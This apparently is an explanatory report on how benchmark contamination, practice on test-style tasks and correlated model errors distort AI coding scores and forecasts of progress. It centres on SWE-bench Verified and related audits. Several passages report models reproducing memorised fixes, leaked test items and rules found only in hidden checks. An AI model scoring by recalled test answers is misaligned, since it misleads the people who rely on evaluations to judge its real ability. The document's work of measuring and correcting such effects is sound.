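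OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench, and it became the standard measure of AI programming. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, because many of the tasks were faulty and solutions had leaked into training data.

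OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the automatic checks required details that the description didn't mention, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the checks covered extra features that weren't in the description.

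Contamination helps more on faulty tasks, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which wasn't in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. If the model solved all 31 tasks this way, memorization added about 6 points to its score.

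Claude Opus 5 later scored 97%, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers faulted, whether by reproducing memorized fixes or by guessing the missing details from each project's conventions.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for a Django bug after seeing part of its description. Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a bug and the corrected line of code when given only the task's ID number.

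The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is less convincing. The model reproduced four lines of code and a comment from Astropy, an astronomy package, word for word. But those lines were in Astropy's public code until the fix deleted them, so the model may have memorized the project's code and not the solution.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. Its evidence shows that leading models had seen some of the solutions and that this sometimes helped them, but OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recall or how much this raised its score.

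Chen and colleagues measured both, though mostly for smaller models. Human experts revealed each task's description to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and checked whether it supplied details it hadn't been given. Every model showed evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual fix or the checks on more than 18%.

The team then used software to disguise the projects. It reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the code did. For example, Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

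| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The team tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop is not comparable with the others. For the other three models, rewording the description alone lowered scores by at most 2 points, while renaming alone lowered them by 6 to 7.

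Strange names could make any project harder to work on, so Chen and colleagues also disguised the 110 newer tasks. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of them with or without the disguise, but the sample is small. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks. The step counts are stronger evidence, since the disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more steps on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the newer tasks.

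The drops of 6 to 11 points are a reasonable estimate of how much these three models gained from knowing the projects. They probably overstate the effect of training on the test material itself, because part of the gain comes from general familiarity with the code, which also helps human programmers find bugs faster in a project like Django. That familiarity is useful for work on these projects but not on a company's private code.

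The forgetting experiments are consistent with these results. Popular projects like Django probably appear in training data many times, in successive versions and in copies inside other projects. Bordt and colleagues found that this kind of spaced repetition is the hardest to forget. Contamination can therefore add several points to scores on the most widely used coding test, even if its effect on an obscure set of questions is negligible.

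### What has replaced it

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built from a wider range of projects. OpenAI's questioning method had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could recite a complete fix. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of the new test. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and called for tests written from scratch by experienced programmers. Contamination had also become a concern. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 in April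 included a note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, and that Anthropic's screening for Claude Opus 4.7 flagged some problems in three SWE-bench tests.

No single test has become the new standard. Some companies now report scores on their own private tests, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. Keeping a test private prevents its questions from spreading on the web, but as Ganhotra points out, nobody outside the company can check the result.

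Independent researchers are also writing new tasks and publishing only some of them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) collected 100 programming tasks from working engineers, released 24 and held back 76. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pigott chose the final tasks partly because they were difficult for current models, so later models may score higher through mean reversion, even if they weren't trained on any of the tasks.

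## How do contamination and common training data mislead a forecast?

Contamination, like private testing on Chatbot Arena, distorts a trend mainly when its amount changes from one model to the next. If newer models have seen more of a test than older ones, a forecaster can mistake the resulting rise in scores for progress in ability.

### Steady and changing contamination

Let c be the share of a test's items that are contaminated for a given model, p the model's score on clean items, and q its score on contaminated ones. Then

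observed score = (1 − c)p + cq

Suppose the best model scores 50% on a test that hasn't leaked. A year later, a new model would score 60% on clean items, but it has trained on 20% of the test and gets 95% of those items right. Its published score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95%, or 67%. The rise of 17 points has two parts:

rise = (1 − new c) × (rise in p) + (rise in c) × (q − old p)

In this case the parts are 0.8 × 10 = 8 points from ability and 0.2 × 45 = 9 points from contamination.

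A straight line in logits through the published scores of 50% and 67% gives a forecast of 80% for the following year. The clean scores of 50% and 60% would have given 69%. If c stays at 20%, the published score will be 74%, so the forecast will be 6 points above the published score and 11 points too high as an estimate of underlying ability.

The table compares this case with four others. In all of them, the clean score goes from 50% to 60% to 69%.

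| Contaminated share in years 0, 1 and 2 | Published scores, years 0 and 1 | Forecast for year 2 | Published score in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 59%, 67% | 74% | 74% |
| 0%, 20%, 20% | 50%, 67% | 80% | 74% |
| 0%, 20%, 40% | 50%, 67% | 80% | 80% |
| 20%, 0%, 0% | 59%, 60% | 61% | 69% |

Contamination mainly shifts the level of a score trend if it is steady, but changes the slope if it varies. With steady 20% contamination, the forecast of the published score is accurate, although it overstates ability by 5 points. If contamination stops, as it might after a developer cleans its training data, the published score barely rises despite a year of real progress, and the next forecast is too low.

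When contamination keeps growing, the forecast of 80% comes true even though the clean score is only 69%.

### Does contamination really change between models?

Contamination can differ greatly between models of the same period, according to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). Researchers let four base models keep writing after answering a test question, then counted how many other items from the same test the models reproduced in full, including the reference answers. On HumanEval, the share reproduced was 96% for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, 74% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base.

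It can also change between releases from one developer. The same researchers ran two Kimi models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. An automatic judge found nine tasks where Kimi K3.1 Pro stated a rule that appeared only in the hidden checks, and one where its predecessor, Kimi K3, did. A trend through these two models would probably include some change in c.

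The researchers corrected the base models' scores by marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four. DeepSeek's and Tencent's models lost less than 1.5 points each.

This correction lowers scores too much, because a model could have solved some of the leaked items anyway. On GSM8K, 80% of the items had leaked to ERNIE, and the correction cut its score from 91% to 17%. The remaining 17 points all come from the other 20% of items, so ERNIE must have answered about 86% of those correctly. If those items were clean, contamination added only about 5 points to the score. But the search counted only word-for-word copies, so some of them may have leaked too. The true effect is probably between 5 and 74 points, which is too wide a range to use for correcting a forecast.

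Contamination can also make progress look slower than it is. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) flagged a SWE-bench Verified task as contaminated if the model had apparently trained on the project and the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Removing the flagged tasks lowered 2023 models' scores by about 40% of their original value, but 2025 models' scores by only 5%. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better.

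The formula gives almost the same result when contamination stays constant. If c is 20% and q is 95%, a model with a clean score of 20% has a published score of 35%, so removing the contaminated items lowers its score by a relative 43%. A model with a clean score of 75% has a published score of 79%, and the relative drop is 5%. As in the GSM1k comparison, memorised answers add less to a stronger model's score, so the published score rises by 44 points between the two models while the clean score rises by 55.

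### Practice for the test

A developer can raise a model's score without using any test items by training it on the same kind of task. For a multiple-choice test, that might mean adding thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. It is legitimate, and the model does learn something, but a forecaster who compares a model trained this way with one that wasn't may mistake the effect of that training for a broader improvement.

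The team tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report adding question-and-answer data to pre-training. To compare models with equal training compute, the team fitted

score = g + a × max(0, log C − k) + θN

Here g is the score from guessing, C is the model's training compute, and k is the level of log compute below which models only guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at the same compute.

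The team then trained every model on the same data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics problems, and tested it again. The table shows the newer models' lead in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Lead without extra practice | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | about 0 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | about 0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
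| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | about 0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | about 0 |

On the two main tests, MMLU and GSM8K, the lead disappeared. The leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 remained statistically significant, possibly because the practice material didn't fit these tests well. Most practice questions had four options, while most MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the team cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

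After heavy practice, scores still rose steadily with training compute, so strong and weak models still differed. The results don't fit the explanation that practice made all the models alike.

Memorised test items probably don't explain the newer models' lead either. The usual way to score ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, is to check which answer text a model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had almost no lead under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 11 to 12 points, and giving all the models equal practice removed nearly all of that lead. The lead apparently came from being better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than from greater knowledge.

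The main danger for a forecaster is that practice for the tests gives a one-time gain. Older models improved much more from the extra practice than newer ones, presumably because the newer ones already had most of the benefit. A trend fitted while developers are adopting the new training data will be too steep once they have all adopted it. Practice could also account for some of the sixfold yearly reduction in compute that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributed to better training methods.

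These results come from base models released up to mid-2024. The team found the same pattern in 36 models tuned to follow instructions or chat, but did not test reasoning models. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the progress since then comes from practice.

### Does equal practice make benchmarks agree?

If uneven practice distorts scores, giving models equal practice should make their rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 24 benchmarks with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Before ranking the models on a benchmark, they fine-tuned each one on that benchmark's training questions, which are separate from its test questions.

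The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks on average put 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After practice, the largest single component of the scores explained 86% of their variation.

Some of the apparent differences in ability between models may therefore come from unequal preparation for the tests. Unequal preparation could also explain part of the second factor that several studies have found in published scores, although those studies covered much larger commercial models. Someone forecasting published scores should still keep the second factor, because companies publish results for models that have not had equal practice.

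### Why twenty models can count as two

A trend fitted to 20 models rests on fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence, because developers train on much of the same web text. Their models can therefore learn the same false facts and the same leaked answers. Some developers also train on text written by other companies' models, which passes on those models' mistakes.

The formula for correlated benchmarks applies here too: n models whose errors all have a correlation of r with each other are worth

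n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 20/10.5, or about two. Even a thousand models would not get beyond 1/r, which is exactly two.

Suppose the errors of 20 models each have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors were independent, their average would have a standard error of 0.9 points and a 95% interval of 1.8 points each way. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2.9 points and the interval should be 5.7 points each way. A forecaster who used the narrower interval would capture the true value about 45% of the time.

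### How correlated are models' errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on HELM's version of MMLU, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

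Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company. This matters for frontier forecasts because they use only the strongest models.

Shared training data isn't the only possible reason two models make the same mistakes. Some wrong options look plausible to anyone, and an error in the answer key can make two correct models appear to share a mistake. But these causes don't explain how closely some pairs agree. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A forecaster therefore can't always tell which models are related.

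*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of simulated models with the same error rates but independent errors was right about 94% of the time.

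When models make correlated mistakes on items, the errors in their scores are also correlated. If the error comes from which items happened to be chosen, its correlation between two models' scores equals the correlation between their mistakes on single items. Each score in Kohli's set of nine models had a standard error of about 1.5 points on 1,000 items. The average of the nine scores has a standard error of about 1.0, whereas independent errors would give 0.5.

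The 0.39 figure applies only to this kind of luck, on one kind of task. Models can also depart from a trend together because a new training method spreads or a test leaks, but Kohli did not measure these effects.

### What shared errors do to predictions

Any error that past and future models share, such as steady contamination, can make a forecast of ability wrong even when the forecast of the published score is accurate. Adding more past models won't help, because their scores all contain the same error.

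Errors shared only by models of the same period do more damage to the slope. Suppose a forecaster fits a line to four yearly generations of five models each, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a generation but none between generations. The standard error of the slope is then √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, times what the usual formula gives. An estimated rise of 8 points a year with a margin of 2 points should have a margin of about 3.5.

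A backtest can also look too accurate if other models from the held-out model's family stay in the data. Bowyer and colleagues avoided this by holding out the whole family. For forecasts of future models, holding out every model released after a given date is even better.

### Private and newly written items

Keeping some items private lets a forecaster check for contamination without inspecting the training data. If the public and private items are equally hard, the gap between a model's scores on them estimates c(q − p), the points that contamination adds. The trend is still usable if this gap stays steady, but may be too steep if the gap grows.

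*GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks each combine several mental skills, has both public and private items. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two sets had a correlation of about 0.97. The typical difference between them was well below the standard error of a single estimate, and no model stood out for doing better on the public items. This is good evidence that leakage had not yet distorted the test, although the public items could still leak into later models' training data.

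A large effect can go undetected with a small private set. In the worked example, contamination raised the score from 60% to 67%. With 500 public and 500 private items, the gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 7-point difference would just be detectable. With 100 of each, the standard error would be 6.8 points, nearly as large as the gap itself. Averaging the gap over many models reduces the error less than averaging independent measurements would, because the models all answered the same items and tend to fail on the same ones.

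If a test has no private items, a forecaster could track the score on only the items that are still hard and haven't leaked. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that these few items provide much of the remaining information in a contaminated, partly saturated test. But with 50 such items, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for a model that gets half right.

New questions don't remove the effect of practice either. The Open LLM Leaderboard's organisers considered GPQA and MuSR free of contamination, because GPQA's makers restrict access to its questions and MuSR was still new when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it. Newer models still scored higher on both tests, but their lead disappeared once all the models had equal practice.

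### Recent items predict better than old ones

Dated items let a forecaster see how a model's performance changes with their age. Thomas and colleagues used 12 collections of dated items, such as patents to classify and biomedical questions to answer. They tested 13 open models, six of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 entries. They used each entry's scores on earlier items to predict its score on the next year's or month's items. They also ran the monthly test on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, using published results for 28 models.

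The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points. Chronos-2 is a neural network trained to forecast many kinds of time series.

| Forecasting method | Next year, 12 collections | Next month, 10 collections | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Straight line | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
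| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Every method that took dates into account did better than the plain average, which is how most benchmarks report a score. The more complicated methods were clearly better than the latest score only for the monthly forecasts on the main collections. A single month's score depends more on luck, so it helps to include earlier months with less weight. Exponential smoothing does this with the rule

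new forecast = w × latest score + (1 − w) × previous forecast

If w is 0.5, the latest three scores get weights of 50%, 25% and 12.5%.

Contamination could explain some of the advantage of recent items, since older ones are more likely to be in the training data. Thomas and colleagues checked this on LiveCodeBench by using only problems published after each model's training cutoff, both to make the forecasts and to score them. Forecasts from the latest month's score still had 39% lower error than forecasts from the average of all earlier months, so contamination doesn't explain the whole advantage.

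Another cause is that text changes over time. The team trained small models, each on web text from a single year, and found that each model best predicted text from nearby years. The models did worse on text from a given number of years after their training year than on text from the same number of years before it. This matters for a forecast, which concerns later text.

Old test items can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, the average score from all earlier years favoured Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning was the best model in 10 of them.

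A more accurate forecast doesn't always give a better ranking. In the monthly tests on the main collections, using the latest score instead of the historical average reduced the error by 20%. But most of that reduction came from errors that all the models shared, such as those that arise when one month's items are unusually hard. After the researchers removed the shared part, the reduction was only 3%, and choosing models by their latest score was no better than choosing them by their average.

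These forecasts concern how existing models perform on later items. They support using recent items to judge how a model will perform soon, but they don't test whether recent items are better for predicting next year's models. Measurements of progress between models should also use items from the same dates, because a change in item difficulty can otherwise look like a change in ability.

### Equal practice and error bars by family

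Equal practice is the best-supported remedy for uneven preparation, but it takes a lot of computing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on H100 processors to fine-tune their models and about 400 to test them. Outsiders also can't fully retrain the closed models that set most records. The adjusted score measures what a model can do after preparation, so it is the wrong target for forecasting the next published record.

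Grouping error bars by model family, known as clustering, takes almost no extra work. It allows any correlation between errors within a family but assumes that errors in different families are independent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it when they compared newer and older models.

Kohli's results suggest that the assumption is often wrong. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. Each of the three most similar pairs contained models from different developers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers left the equivalent of 1.9 independent models, fewer than the full set of nine.

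With those two correlations, 20 models in four families of five have an average correlation of 0.40, and the formula gives the equivalent of 2.3 independent models. Ordinary error bars for their average score are calculated as if there were 20 independent models, and error bars grouped by family as if there were about 7. Grouping therefore helps, but the interval is still too narrow by a factor of about 1.8.

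Grouping models by family is better suited to estimating how much newer models have gained on older ones than to estimating how good either set is, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out in the difference. It also needs a reasonable number of families. With only four, the error bars themselves are very uncertain.
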